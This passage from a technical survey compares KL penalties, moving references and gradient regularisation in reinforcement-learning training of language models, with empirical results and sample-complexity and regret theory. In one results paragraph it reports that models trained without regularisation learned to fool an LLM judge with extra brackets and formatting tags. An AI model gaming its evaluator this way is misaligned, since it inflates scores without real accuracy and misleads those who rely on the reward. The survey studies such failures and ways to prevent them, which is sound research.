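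DAPO drops the KL penalty, arguing that the policy moves far from the initial model anyway when it is trained on long reasoning, but doesn't test the removal by itself. Its ordinary GRPO run scored 30% on the 2024 AIME, and five changes other than removing the penalty, added one at a time, raised this to 50%. Even if a policy moves far without a penalty, it might have done as well or better with a weak one.

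Ackermann and colleagues list GLM-4.5 and Olmo 3 as large models trained without the penalty, and Kimi K2 as one trained with it.

### Evidence for keeping it

In July 2025, Liu, Diao and colleagues at NVIDIA argued in *Scaling Up RL* for keeping a small penalty in long training runs. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on mathematics, code, science, puzzles and instruction following, with β = 0.0001. They wanted to avoid entropy collapse, in which a policy becomes nearly certain of each next token. Its responses to a prompt then become alike, and GRPO learns little from them.

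In the NVIDIA team's comparison, entropy fell sharply early in training without a penalty. The small penalty reduced the fall, and so did DAPO's change to clipping. Clipping usually limits the rise in a token's probability to 20% per batch, so a token at 1% can reach only about 1.2%. DAPO raises the limit to 28%, which lets the probability of rare tokens rise faster. The NVIDIA team used both the penalty and a wider clipping range. Their comparison measured entropy, so it doesn't show how much the penalty improved accuracy.

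In *APO*, Hong, Guo and colleagues (2025) trained a 3-billion-parameter model that takes images and text, and measured its accuracy on two benchmarks of mathematical reasoning with images.

| Training | MathVista | MathVerse |
|---|---|---|
| None | 57.8 | 35.0 |
| GRPO without a penalty | 64.1 | 38.9 |
| GRPO with a penalty | 60.5 | 37.5 |
| GRPO with a penalty adjusted for difficulty | 66.1 | 40.1 |

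Without the penalty, MathVista accuracy rose quickly but later declined. The researchers attribute the decline to forgetting. The penalty made accuracy rise more slowly, but it kept rising, and the model did better on general benchmarks. The model trained without the penalty still scored higher on both reasoning tests, so a developer who cared only about reasoning and stopped training at the right time would have been better off without it.

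The method in the last row of the table is a compromise that weakens the penalty on correct answers to hard questions. It multiplies β by 1 − exp(e·(d − 1)), where d is the share of sampled answers that are wrong. Correct answers get 74% of the usual penalty when four of eight answers are correct, and 29% when only one is. This is meant to let the policy learn from rare successes on problems that the reference can hardly solve.

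In *Ring-Zero*, Tang, Cao and colleagues (2026) trained models with 104 billion and 1 trillion parameters to reason, starting from pretrained models that had seen no supervised examples of reasoning. They tested removing the penalty only on the smaller model, where entropy collapsed and the reward crashed. Training with the penalty stayed stable.

The trillion-parameter model's first stage of reinforcement learning used a penalty with β = 0.0001. The researchers then fine-tuned the original pretrained model on short, correct answers from that stage and ran a second stage of reinforcement learning without a penalty. They thought a penalty would needlessly restrict exploration. Accuracy on the 2026 AIME was 84.2% after the first stage, 88.1% after fine-tuning and 92.5% after the second stage. The researchers also changed how the loss weighted long responses in the second stage, so the gain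 from that stage may not come from dropping the penalty. The result still shows that a very large model can train stably without one.

It is surprising that β = 0.0001 has any effect. If a correct answer gets a reward of 1, a KL of 100 per response lowers the average reward by only 0.01, as much as a drop of one percentage point in accuracy. Such a weak penalty hardly changes which policy is best, so it probably helps mainly by changing the course of training.

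*DeepSeek-V3.2* reports that the best penalty strength varies by domain, and that a weak penalty or none can work better for mathematics. However, the model was trained with rule-based rewards for reasoning tasks and a reward model for general ones, so the variation could come from the type of reward rather than the domain.

### Moving the reference

Developers can also keep the penalty and change the reference. With a fixed reference, the KL term grows as the policy improves and can dominate the loss, as the NVIDIA team observed. They used a hard reset, which replaces the reference with a recent copy of the policy and clears the optimiser's record of past gradients. They did this by hand when validation scores fell or stopped improving.

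When the first run was extended without a reset, its score on a programming benchmark dropped sharply. After a hard reset of the reference and the optimiser, with the same settings, validation scores kept improving. Because both were reset together, we can't tell which mattered. Some later resets also came with new training data, a different reward or more responses per prompt.

Zhang and Ba move the reference gradually. They set its weights to a running average of the policy's weights:

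new reference weights = c · old reference weights + (1 − c) · policy weights.

The best setting tested was c = 0.99 with an update every ten training steps. At that setting, the original model's share of the average halves about every 690 steps.

Their analysis of the training dynamics shows how this differs from a fixed reference. Suppose that the reward keeps pushing the weights in one direction and the reference updates at every step. Let α be the learning rate and λ a measure of how quickly the KL divergence grows in that direction. The policy settles at a constant distance ahead of the reference, and both keep moving at a fraction

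(1 − c) / (1 − c + αβλ)

of the speed the policy would have without a penalty. If αβλ is 0.01 and c is 0.99, the policy moves at half speed. If c is 1, the reference is fixed and the fraction is zero, so the policy eventually stops. An averaged reference therefore limits the policy's speed, while a fixed one limits its total distance.

In the search-engine experiment described earlier, replacing the fixed reference with an averaged one raised accuracy from 31.2% to 34.8%. Zhang and Ba also report that the averaged reference improved results on all six of their mathematics tests and raised the mean score from 50.3% to 52.8%. They still needed a small positive β to prevent collapse when training all of a model's weights.

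### Resets or a decaying β?

As the three-response example showed, k rounds at strength β with a reset between them have the same optimum as one round at β/k, so resets may just be a complicated way to weaken the penalty. Ackermann and colleagues tested this in February 2026 by training models to summarise Reddit posts. The table shows how often a gold reward model preferred the models' summaries to human-written ones.

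| Model | Fixed reference | Regular resets |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia, 1 billion parameters | 62.2% | 78.1% |
| Pythia, 2.8 billion | 68.5% | 76.4% |
| Qwen2.5, 0.5 billion | 54.1% | 70.2% |
| Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion | 82.5% | 82.0% |

For the smallest Pythia model, no fixed β worked as well as resetting the reference. The researchers then kept the original reference and lowered the penalty to β/2 in the second round, β/3 in the third, and so on. This worked better than a constant β but not as well as the resets.

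They attribute the difference to how training proceeds. After each reset, the gradient was large and the reward rose quickly. Once the reward levelled off, the gradient shrank and the reward model became more accurate on the policy's responses. The researchers suggest that errors in a reward model often form sharp peaks, and that long training within a round moves the policy to a flatter region where the reward is more reliable. A reset then keeps the policy near that region, whereas a decaying β does not.

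But the two methods may have had different optima. Their optima match only under a reverse-KL penalty, and the researchers used a standard implementation that puts the KL estimate in the loss. This usually acts more like a forward-KL penalty. Suppose two responses start out equally likely and have rewards of 1 and 0. With a forward-KL penalty, two rounds at β = 0.5 give the better response a probability of 93%, while one round at β = 0.25 gives it 89%. A weaker effective penalty could therefore explain some of the advantage of resets, although the researchers tested many fixed values of β, which makes this less likely to be the whole explanation.

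### Penalising the gradient

If flat regions are what matters, training could aim for them directly. Ackermann and colleagues do this with gradient regularisation, which maximises

expected reward − γ · ‖gradient of expected reward‖²,

where γ sets the strength. There is no reference policy. At each update, the method computes the gradient, shifts the weights slightly along it and computes the gradient again. The difference shows how to make the gradient smaller. This raised the time for an update from 60 to 150 milliseconds, which matters little when generating the responses takes 7.4 seconds.

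On a general instruction-following task with a learned reward model, a 3-billion-parameter model won 59.2% of comparisons with gradient regularisation, 52.8% with a KL penalty, 49.2% with resets and 44.2% with none of these. The researchers also trained two smaller models on school mathematics, checking answers with either a fixed rule or a small language model as the judge. The table shows the models' true accuracy.

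| Model and reward | No regularisation | KL penalty | Gradient regularisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion, rule | 52.1% | 44.2% | 56.2% |
| 1.5 billion, rule | 72.9% | 72.4% | 75.7% |
| 0.5 billion, judge | 20.7% | 24.2% | 41.0% |
| 1.5 billion, judge | 1.9% | 55.5% | 67.8% |

Without regularisation, the models learned to confuse the judge with extra brackets and formatting tags. Gradient regularisation did best in every row, but the comparison somewhat favours it because the researchers did not tune β for these tasks and used a higher learning rate for gradient regularisation. Their theory assumes continuous actions, which text does not have. They also warn that the method could lead a policy to a flat region where the reward is wrong.

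### Stability or improvement

Huang, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested in *ARMOR* whether a KL penalty can keep a training run from getting worse after its peak. They trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen mathematics model with DAPO until its accuracy on the 2024 AIME peaked at 140 steps. They then continued training from there with different values of β, using the peak model as the reference.

| β | Accuracy on the 2024 AIME during further training |
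|---|---|
| 0 | Fell immediately |
| 0.001 to 0.1 | Improved briefly, then fell |
| 1 | Stayed stable but did not improve |

In the DAPO run, the training reward kept rising while accuracy on the AIME fell. The same check of the final answer determined both, so the policy was learning habits that worked on the training problems but not on new ones, rather than exploiting a faulty reward.

Huang and colleagues attribute the failure to the direction of the penalty, because reverse KL only weakly penalises a policy for abandoning solutions that the reference would use. In their measurements, a larger β reduced the reverse KL much more than the forward KL. But their main runs used K3 in the loss, which gives a forward-KL gradient for each token, and they saw the same pattern with K2, which gives a reverse-KL gradient. The direction alone therefore seems unlikely to explain the failure. Both versions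 compute the penalty only on text that the current policy generates, so neither does much to bring back a method that the policy has stopped using.

ARMOR includes one correct answer written by the reference model in every group of responses. It also optimises a mixture of the policy and the reference instead of the policy alone. After 200 more training steps, accuracy rose from 37.1% to 43.0% on the 2024 AIME and from 15.2% to 18.1% on the 2025 AIME. The 2025 gain is better evidence, because ARMOR's developers used the 2024 test to choose which version of the model to report.

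Adding the reference's answers without the mixture kept training stable but led to lower accuracy. Using the mixture without those answers raised accuracy at first, but accuracy then collapsed. Updating the reference every 80 to 160 steps worked better than never updating it, so a fixed reference can limit this method too.

### Why the results disagree

The school-mathematics experiment comes closest to a controlled test of why the penalty helps in some runs and not in others. It compared training with and without the penalty under two types of reward, one from a rule and one from a judge. With the rule, the penalty lowered the smaller model's accuracy by 8 points and made almost no difference to the larger model's. With the judge, it raised the smaller model's accuracy by 3.5 points and the larger model's by 54. This supports dropping the penalty when the reward is reliable, although the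 larger model had only one run per setting.

A model can get worse even with a reliable reward, as Huang and colleagues found when they rewarded only correct final answers. Verifiable rewards remove one reason for the penalty, but long training can still make the policy unstable or narrow its behaviour.

The length of training probably explains part of the disagreement. In the study by Hong and colleagues, the run without the penalty did better early on and the run with it did better later, with the same data, model and reward. A short experiment could therefore miss the penalty's benefit. A moderate penalty may also only postpone the decline, based on the results of Huang and colleagues.

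Numerical mismatch between the generation and training software is another possible cause. In Ring-Zero's run without a penalty, the gap between the two programs' probabilities kept growing. That alone doesn't show that the mismatch caused the collapse, but Tang and colleagues also ran a comparison that changed only how they corrected for the mismatch. Training collapsed within about 800 steps when they used the generation program for both probabilities in each token's importance weight, but remained stable when they used the training program for the current policy's probability.

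Nobody in these studies tested whether the KL penalty becomes unnecessary once the mismatch between programs is fixed. One of DeepSeek's other protections against the mismatch is to discard below-average responses when the current policy has moved too far from the one that generated them. The developers count the mismatch as part of that distance. This may be one reason they can use a weak penalty or none for mathematics.

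Stale samples can also make training unstable, and a penalty helped in the asynchronous runs by Shah and colleagues. But stale samples can't easily explain why DAPO worked without a penalty and Ring-Zero did not, because both took 16 gradient steps on each batch of responses, at least early in training.

The starting model is an even less convincing explanation. Liu, Diao and colleagues say the case for removing the penalty often applies to pretrained models, while a model already able to reason benefits from keeping it. Tang and colleagues, by contrast, needed the penalty when starting from a pretrained model and dropped it after fine-tuning on reasoning. The two projects also differed in model size, clipping and training data, so neither policy gives a general rule.

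Clipping may matter more. DAPO ignores a token once its probability has risen by more than the upper limit allows. Ring-Zero caps the token's weight at 5 but never ignores it, because its developers wanted rare reasoning steps to become common quickly. When they compared four algorithms with all other settings the same, the ones that most increased the probability of rare tokens learned fastest but were also the least stable. A KL penalty is more necessary when the limits on each update are this loose, but none of these studies compared tight and loose clipping both with and without the penalty.

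## Why can the penalised objective be learned from fewer samples?

Finding a policy whose average reward is within ε of the best possible generally takes a number of samples proportional to 1/ε². Coming within ε of the best penalised value can take only about 1/(βε) samples when ε is small compared with β. Reducing ε tenfold then takes ten times as many samples instead of a hundred times as many.

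*Sharp Analysis for KL-Regularized Contextual Bandits and RLHF* (Zhao, Ye and colleagues, 2024; published at NeurIPS 2025) proved upper and lower bounds of this order for contextual bandits. Suboptimality here means the shortfall in penalised value. A later section considers whether the saving extends to plain reward.

### Where 1/ε² comes from

Suppose a learner has to choose between two responses, A and B. Users either like a response (reward 1) or don't (reward 0), and they like each one about half the time. The learner shows each response n/2 times and compares the average rewards. The typical error in the measured gap is then 1/√n, which is 0.1 after 100 samples and 0.01 after 10,000.

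Without a penalty, the learner picks the response with the higher measured rate. If the true gap between two responses is much larger than the measurement error, the learner will almost certainly pick the better one. If the gap is much smaller than the error, a wrong choice loses very little. The learner does worst when the gap is about as large as the error. With a gap of 0.1 and 100 samples, it picks the wrong response about 16% of the time and loses 0.1 each time.

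To reduce such a loss to ε, the learner has to get the error down to about ε, which takes about 1/ε² samples. For example, going from 100 samples to 10,000 lowers the worst loss only from 0.1 to 0.01.

### A small error moves the policy only slightly

With a KL penalty, the best policy mixes responses A and B, and the mixture changes smoothly with the estimated rewards. If A and B are equally good and the reference policy is uniform, the penalised optimum gives each a probability of 1/2. A learner that overestimates A's advantage over B by δ gives A a probability of 1/(1 + exp(−δ/β)), where β is the penalty coefficient. This is about 1/2 + δ/(4β) when δ is small compared with β.

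The loss is β · KL(π‖π*), by the identity in the first section. For two responses near 50–50, the KL divergence is about twice the squared error in the probability, so the loss is about

β · 2 · (δ/(4β))² = δ²/(8β).

At β = 1, an error of 0.1 gives A a probability of 52.5% and results in a loss of 0.00125. A hundred times as much data reduces the error to 0.01 and the loss to 0.0000125. The loss is then a hundred times smaller, whereas the unpenalised worst case improved only tenfold.

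The loss is quadratic because a small change in the policy has no first-order effect at the objective's maximum. Without a penalty, the learner's policy switches from always choosing A to always choosing B as soon as its estimate for B exceeds its estimate for A.

When two responses are equally good, the unpenalised learner can't choose wrongly, so a fairer comparison uses a case that is hard for both learners. Let A be better than B by δ, but let B score slightly higher in the data. The unpenalised learner picks B and loses δ. The penalised learner stays near 50–50 and loses β · log cosh(δ/(2β)), which is close to δ²/(8β) when δ is well below β.

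| Samples | Error δ | Loss, no penalty | Loss, β = 0.01 | Loss, β = 0.1 | Loss, β = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.043 | 0.012 | 0.00125 |
| 10,000 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.0012 | 0.000125 | 0.0000125 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.0000125 | 0.00000125 | 0.000000125 |

In the β = 0.01 column, the first loss is nearly half the unpenalised one, because an error of 0.1 is ten times β and the policy responds to it almost as sharply as an unpenalised policy would. The loss starts to shrink with the square of the error only when the error falls below about β, which takes about 1/β² samples.

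### The general formula

The same argument works for any number of responses and any reference. Fix a prompt, let r̂ be the estimated reward, and let Δ = r̂ − r be its error on each response. The learner's policy π̂ is the penalised optimum for r̂. Now define

V(t) = β · log Σ_y π_ref(y) · exp( (r(y) + tΔ(y))/β ).

This is the best penalised value when the reward is r + tΔ, so t = 0 corresponds to the true reward and t = 1 to the estimate. Let π_t be the optimal policy for each t, so that π_0 is π* and π_1 is π̂. Differentiating gives

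V′(t) = E_{π_t}[Δ] and V″(t) = Var_{π_t}(Δ)/β,

where the variance measures how much the error differs between responses drawn from π_t.

If the estimates were correct, π̂ would have a value of V(1). Its true value is lower by its average overestimate, E_{π̂}[Δ], which equals V′(1). Its suboptimality is therefore

J(π*) − J(π̂) = V(0) − V(1) + V′(1).

The right-hand side is the height of the curve V at t = 0 above the tangent line drawn at t = 1. By Taylor's theorem, that height is half the second derivative at some point s between 0 and 1, so

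J(π*) − J(π̂) = Var_{π_s}(Δ)/(2β).

In the two-response example, the error is δ on one response and 0 on the other. Its variance under a 50–50 policy is δ²/4, and dividing by 2β gives δ²/(8β) again. The variance of an error that takes two values δ apart is at most δ²/4, so the shortfall in the objective with two responses is never larger than δ²/(8β).

Zhao and colleagues prove a slightly looser version, E_{π_s}[Δ²]/β, which drops the factor of one half and uses the average squared error instead of the variance. Neither change affects how the bound depends on ε. The variance form is more informative, though, because it shows that overestimating every response to a prompt by the same amount does not lower the penalised objective. In the first section's example with three responses and β = 0.5, overestimating response C by 0.1 lowers the objective by 0.0023, while overestimating all three by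 the same amount leaves it unchanged.

A least-squares fit to n noisy rewards has an average squared error proportional to 1/n. The suboptimality is then proportional to 1/(βn), so reducing it to ε takes about 1/(βε) samples. However, the formula averages the error over responses from π_s, a policy between the learner's and the optimal one, whereas the fit is accurate on responses from the policy that collected the data.

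### How earlier analyses arrived at 1/ε²

Several earlier papers studied this same penalised objective and still obtained 1/ε². Zhao, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Sharp Analysis of Offline Policy Learning for f-Divergence-Regularized Contextual Bandits*, name two from 2024, one by Xiong and colleagues on iterative preference learning and one by Xie and colleagues on exploration. Their bounds were correct but loose. The standard argument starts from

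J(π*) − J(π̂) = E_{π̂}[Δ] − E_{π*}[Δ] − β · KL(π*‖π̂).

It drops the last term, which is never positive, and bounds the other two separately by the typical size of the error. That size is proportional to 1/√n, so the number of samples needed is proportional to 1/ε².

In the two-response example, bounding the two averages separately loosens the bound the most. With equally good responses, β = 1 and A overestimated by 0.1, the first average is 0.0525, the second is 0.05 and the KL term is 0.00125. The true loss is 0.00125. Dropping the KL term only doubles this to 0.0025, but bounding the averages separately means adding them, which gives about 0.1. The averages nearly cancel because π̂ and π* are nearly the same policy, and the older argument doesn't use this.

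Fontaine, Berthet and Perchet (2018) had already used curvature to get faster rates in *Regularized Contextual Bandits*. They considered an online advertiser who wants to stay close to a handcrafted policy known to work well, and allowed a KL penalty toward that policy. They divided the possible contexts into cells and learned a separate policy in each. Under suitable conditions, the learning error within the cells shrinks almost in proportion to 1/T, where T is the number of rounds. But the constant in front grows with the inverse fourth power of the distance between the optimal probabilities and zero, so a distance of 0.01 gives a factor of 100 million. That would make the bound useless for text, where nearly every response has a tiny probability.

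In *Fast Rates for Maximum Entropy Exploration*, Tiapkin, Belomestny and colleagues (2023) proved a rate of 1/(βε) for many-step problems with an entropy bonus, which is equivalent to a KL penalty toward a uniform reference. They attributed this rate to the smoothness that regularisation adds and to the explicit formula for the optimal policy, and described the result as the first fast rate obtained through regularisation.

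In their 2024 paper, Zhao and colleagues nevertheless call themselves the first to demonstrate the benefit of KL regularisation theoretically. *Fast Rates for Offline Contextual Bandits with Forward-KL Regularization under Single-Policy Concentrability* (Zhao, Ji and colleagues, 2026), which shares two authors with that paper, credits Tiapkin and colleagues with the first 1/ε result. The 2024 paper added a bound for any reference policy and very general reward models, and a lower bound showing that the rate can't be improved.

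### The coverage coefficient

Zhao and colleagues assume that each response earns a noisy numerical reward between 0 and B, such as a human rating. The learner has a class of candidate reward functions, one of which is correct. The size of this class is measured by N, the number of functions needed to approximate every candidate closely, and the bounds depend on N only through log N. For rewards that are weighted sums of d features, log N is roughly proportional to d. They also assume that the learner can compute the penalised optimum for any candidate exactly, so the bounds cover the number of samples needed but not the difficulty of optimisation.

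The coverage coefficient D measures how well the reference policy's responses reveal the reward of every other response. D² is the smallest number for which

[R′(x, y) − R(x, y)]² ≤ D² · E_{π_ref}[ (R′ − R)² ]

holds for every two candidates R and R′ and every response y that the reference could give to a prompt x. The expectation averages over prompts and the reference's responses. If D is small, two candidates that agree on typical responses from the reference can't disagree much on a rare one.

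Zhao, Ji and colleagues calculate in their 2025 paper that when each response's reward is unrelated to the others, D² is one divided by the probability of the rarest prompt-response pair. In the three-response example, C has a reference probability of 0.1, so D² is 10. With 1,000 equally common prompts of this kind, it would be 10,000. For whole texts, it would be enormous.

D² can be much smaller when responses share features. If the reward is a weighted sum of d features, a well-chosen reference reduces D² to about d, regardless of the number of responses. The theory is therefore informative about language models only if their rewards depend on features that many responses share and the reference's responses vary in those features.

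### Two-stage sampling

The algorithm that Zhao and colleagues analyse is short:

1. Collect rewards for m responses from the reference policy and fit a first reward estimate, r̂₀, by least squares.
2. Compute the penalised optimum for r̂₀, which serves as an intermediate policy.
3. Collect rewards for n responses from the intermediate policy.
4. Fit a final estimate, r̂, to all m + n rewards and output the penalised optimum for it.

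With high probability, the final policy has a suboptimality of order ε if m is of order (D²/β²) · log N and n is of order (1/(βε)) · log N. The total is therefore of order

max( D²/β², 1/(βε) ) · log N.

(Both sample sizes also grow with B², which the formula treats as a constant.)

Coverage appears only in the first term, which does not depend on ε. The first stage only has to estimate every reward to within β. After m samples, the average squared error on the reference's responses is about log N/m. By the definition of D, the squared error on any single response is at most D² times this average. Setting this bound equal to β² gives m = D² · log N/β².

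Once every estimated reward is within β of the truth, exp(r̂₀/β) is within a factor of e of its correct value, and so is the normalising sum. The intermediate policy therefore gives each response at least 1/e² of its probability under the optimum, so the second stage's data cover the responses that are likely under the optimum. The policy π_s in the suboptimality formula gives each response at most e⁴, or about 55, times its probability under the intermediate policy, so the expected error under π_s is at most e⁴ times the expected error under the intermediate policy. The final fit reuses the first stage's data so that its estimates are also within β everywhere.

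If all the data came from the reference policy, D² would instead multiply the whole bound, giving about D²/(βε). The table compares the two bounds for β = 0.1 and D² = 1,000, leaving out log N and constants.

| ε | First stage | Second stage | Total | All data from the reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 100,000 | 1,000 | 101,000 | 1,000,000 |
| 0.001 | 100,000 | 10,000 | 110,000 | 10,000,000 |
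| 0.0001 | 100,000 | 100,000 | 200,000 | 100,000,000 |

These figures show only how the costs scale. The proof requires a first stage at least 128 times larger, before counting log N.

The algorithm needs to change policy only once during data collection, and it never samples unusual responses just to learn about them. Zhao and colleagues point out that this suits human feedback, which is expensive to collect while a model is being updated. They contrast the algorithm with hybrid methods, which start from existing data and then need many rounds of new feedback.

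They also tested the idea on synthetic problems with five possible responses and a uniform reference. With preference feedback, splitting the samples equally between the two stages gave much lower suboptimality than drawing the same number from the reference alone. The strength of the penalty also strongly affected how many samples were needed. Because there were so few responses, all equally likely under the reference, these experiments hardly test the case where coverage is poor.

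The additive form depends on how one measures coverage. An alternative measure, C, is the largest factor by which any policy within a certain KL divergence of the reference raises a response's probability. Song and colleagues used it in 2024 to analyse learning from preferences, and their result implies that about C²/ε² samples are needed. Zhao and colleagues reduce this to C/(βε), which is smaller whenever ε is below βC, but C is still a multiplying factor. They leave open whether an additive form is possible for this measure.

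### Why no algorithm can do much better

The lower bound applies to every algorithm, including ones that choose their responses adaptively. For β below 1/4 and ε below 1/256, some problem requires at least on the order of

min( 1/(βε), 1/ε² ) · log N

samples. The construction has M equally common prompts with two responses each. One response has an average reward of 1/2 and the other 1/2 + c, and the learner doesn't know which is which. Each prompt is a separate puzzle, so there are 2^M candidate reward functions, and log N is proportional to M.

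Finding the better response to one prompt takes about 1/c² observations of that prompt, or M/c² for all M prompts. With fewer, the learner will often give the better response a probability of one half or less. The loss from each such mistake is at least that of a 50–50 policy, which is about c²/(8β) when c is small compared with β. In the proof, c is set proportional to √(βε), which makes the average loss about ε and M/c² proportional to M/(βε).

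If ε is larger than about β/64, the proof uses a gap c large enough that the loss from a mistake is proportional to c instead of c². Setting c proportional to ε then gives a lower bound on the order of M/ε² samples, which is the ordinary rate, so the lower bound is no smaller than usual when the penalty is weak relative to ε.

The upper and lower bounds match, apart from constants and logarithms, only when the second stage uses most of the samples, which happens when ε is below about β/D² (0.0001 in the table's example). As ε rises from there to β = 0.1, the algorithm's sample count stays near D²/β² while the lower bound keeps falling, so a better algorithm or a stronger lower bound may be possible.

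These results matter little for very weak penalties. The NVIDIA team in the previous section trained with β = 0.0001. At that strength, the faster rate begins only once ε falls to about 0.0001, and reaching that accuracy at the ordinary rate takes on the order of 100 million samples. The faster rate therefore can't explain why such a small penalty helped.

The penalty in the usual GRPO code acts more like a forward KL. In the 2026 paper, Zhao, Ji and colleagues prove that 1/(βε) is also the right rate for a forward-KL penalty when the data are fixed in advance. In the two-response example, a small error lowers the penalised objective by about δ²/(8β) under either penalty. The general proof is harder because the forward KL can be almost flat in some directions, with curvature as small as the lowest probability in the reference policy. A simple argument would therefore give a reduction that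 grows as that probability shrinks. They avoid this by deliberately underestimating uncertain rewards. As with the reverse KL, the rate returns to 1/ε² when the penalty is weak.

### Learning from preferences

Zhao and colleagues extend the algorithm to pairwise comparisons. At each stage, the learner fits a Bradley–Terry reward model to people's choices between pairs of the policy's responses.

Comparisons can't reveal a reward error that is the same for every response to a prompt, but such an error doesn't make the learned policy worse. The definition of coverage therefore allows a separate shift for each prompt and measures the disagreement between two candidate reward functions by how much their difference varies across the reference policy's responses.

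The sample sizes depend on D, β and ε as before, but a factor of e^B replaces B² because comparisons carry little information about large differences in reward. People pick the worse of two responses 0.67% of the time if their rewards differ by 5 and 0.25% of the time if they differ by 6, so telling these cases apart takes many comparisons. The factor e^B is 2.7 when rewards go up to 1 and 148 when they go up to 5. It is common in the theory of preference learning, but the lower bound for comparisons doesn't contain it, so it may overstate how many samples are needed.

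The guarantee also requires bounded rewards, which a developer can ensure by clipping the reward model's output. Zhao and colleagues note that direct preference optimization does not bound rewards, which makes overfitting more likely.

*Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* (Kim, Yun and colleagues, 2026) analyses a version of DPO that collects new comparisons from the current policy in every round. It assumes that the log-ratio of the optimal policy to the reference is a weighted sum of known features, plus a constant for each prompt. If each batch is large enough, an update moves the policy into a region around the optimum where coverage is better, so the next batch is more informative. This is the same mechanism as in two-stage sampling, repeated over many rounds.

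They also prove a limit for learners trained only on comparisons between the starting policy's responses. In the worst case, once n is large, KL(π*‖π̂) is at least proportional to C/n, where C measures how poorly a policy as far from the optimum as the starting one can cover the optimum. The error still shrinks at the fast 1/n rate, but poor coverage multiplies the number of comparisons needed to reach any given accuracy. Kim and colleagues address this by choosing some of the comparisons before training so that together they measure every feature well. Their method then needs only two rounds, and the number of comparisons it requires no longer depends on the starting policy's coverage.

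## How large are the losses while the policy is still learning?

The sample counts in the previous section concern only the final policy. A learner that serves real users also loses something with every poor choice it makes along the way, and regret adds up these losses. Over T rounds,

Regret(T) = Σ_t [ J(π*) − J(π_t) ],

where π_t is the policy in round t. J is the penalised objective, so the penalised optimum has zero regret even if another policy would earn more reward.

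With a penalty, the curvature argument implies that the loss in round t is roughly proportional to 1/t, and the sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/T is about log T. Without a penalty, the worst-case loss shrinks only like 1/√t, and the sum of 1/√t over T rounds is about 2√T. Over a million rounds, the first sum is about 14 and the second is about 2,000. The losses shrink this fast only if the learner keeps collecting data on the actions that matter.

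### Optimism and KL-UCB

A learner that acts as if its reward estimates were accurate can get stuck. If the best action does badly in its first few trials, the learner may stop choosing it and never correct the estimate. The usual remedy, called optimism, is to add a bonus to each estimate, with larger bonuses for more uncertain estimates. Trying an action with a high optimistic estimate then either earns a good reward or shows that the estimate was too high.

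Zhao, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Logarithmic Regret for Online KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning*, applied optimism to the penalised objective in an algorithm called KL-UCB, where UCB stands for "upper confidence bound". Ji and colleagues studied a version for K actions and no prompts. Each round has five steps:

1. Count how many times the learner has tried each action, N(a).
2. Compute each action's average reward so far and its bonus, √(2·log(TK/δ)/N(a)), using 1 in place of N(a) for an untried action.
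3. Add the two and clip the sum to lie between 0 and 1. This is the optimistic reward r̂(a).
4. Set the policy to the penalised optimum for these rewards, π(a) ∝ π_ref(a) · exp(r̂(a)/β).
5. Sample an action from this policy and observe its reward.

For a constant δ, the probability is at least 1 − 2δ that, in every round, every average differs from the true reward by at most its bonus.

With K = 10, T = 1,000,000 and δ = 0.05, the bonus is about 6.2/√N(a). It stays above 1 for an action's first 38 trials, so at first every optimistic reward is 1 and the policy equals the reference. Suppose the learner has later tried action A 10,000 times with an average reward of 0.6, and action B 400 times with an average of 0.5. The optimistic rewards are then 0.66 for A and 0.81 for B. At β = 0.1 with a uniform reference, KL-UCB chooses B about 4.4 times as often as A. Without the bonuses, it would choose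 B 0.37 times as often as A.

Optimism also makes it possible to bound the loss using only the learner's own data. The loss formula in the previous section averages the reward error over a policy between the learner's and the optimal one, but the data come from the learner's policy. If every error is an overestimate, the learner's policy puts extra probability on the actions with large errors, so the average squared error is at least as large under that policy as under the intermediate one.

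For example, suppose A has a known reward of 0.5, β = 0.1 and the reference is uniform. If the learner estimates B's reward as 0.9 when it is 0.1, it chooses B 98% of the time and soon corrects the estimate. If it instead estimates 0.1 when the reward is 0.9, it chooses B only about once in 56 rounds, so the error lasts much longer. The loss per round is 0.39 in both cases.

### Logarithmic regret for general rewards

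Zhao and colleagues proved that, with high probability, the regret of KL-UCB is at most of order

(1/β) · d · log(N·T/δ),

where N is the number of candidate reward functions and d is their eluder dimension. It was the first regret bound for contextual bandits with a KL penalty to grow with log T instead of √T. Unlike the bound for two-stage sampling, it doesn't require the reference policy to have good coverage.

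The eluder dimension measures how often new observations can surprise the learner. A prompt and response are surprising if two candidate reward functions nearly agree on everything observed so far but disagree about this pair. Each new pair's score is the squared disagreement between two candidates, divided by the sum of their total squared disagreement on earlier pairs and a small constant. The score uses the two candidates that make this ratio largest, and it is capped at 1. The eluder dimension is the total score over T rounds for the worst possible sequence of pairs. If K actions have unrelated rewards, an action tried n times has a score of about 1/n, so the total is about K log T. If rewards are weighted sums of a few features, the total depends on the number of features, not the number of actions. For richer classes of reward functions, it can be very large.

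Regret can also grow logarithmically without a KL penalty. Lai and Robbins proved in 1985 that ordinary regret must grow at least logarithmically, and several algorithms achieve their bound, as *Regret Tail Characterization of Optimal Bandit Algorithms with Generic Rewards* (2026) recounts. (One of them, by Cappé and colleagues, is also called KL-UCB but has no reference policy.) But the constant in front of log T depends on the problem. For two actions with normally distributed rewards of variance 1, it is 2 divided by the gap between their average rewards, which gives 20 for a gap of 0.1 and 2,000 for a gap of 0.001. For any T, some gap is small enough to make the regret grow like √T. With a KL penalty, a single logarithmic bound covers every gap.

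### Strong and weak penalties

For K unrelated actions, the general bound becomes (K²/β) · log²T. Ji and colleagues reduced the K² factor to K and proved lower bounds that apply to every algorithm. The table leaves out constants and the less important logarithms.

| Penalty | Regret of KL-UCB, at most | Regret of any algorithm on some problem, at least |
|---|---|---|
| Strong, 1/β below √(T/K) | (K/β) · log²T | (K/β) · log T |
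| Weak, 1/β above √(T/K) | √(KT) | √(KT) |

The first upper bound comes from summing squared bonuses. An action's squared bonus is proportional to (log T)/N(a), where N(a) is the number of times the action has been tried. Summing 1/N(a) over those trials gives another factor of log T. Adding up the K actions and including the factor 1/β from the loss formula gives a bound on the order of K(log T)²/β.

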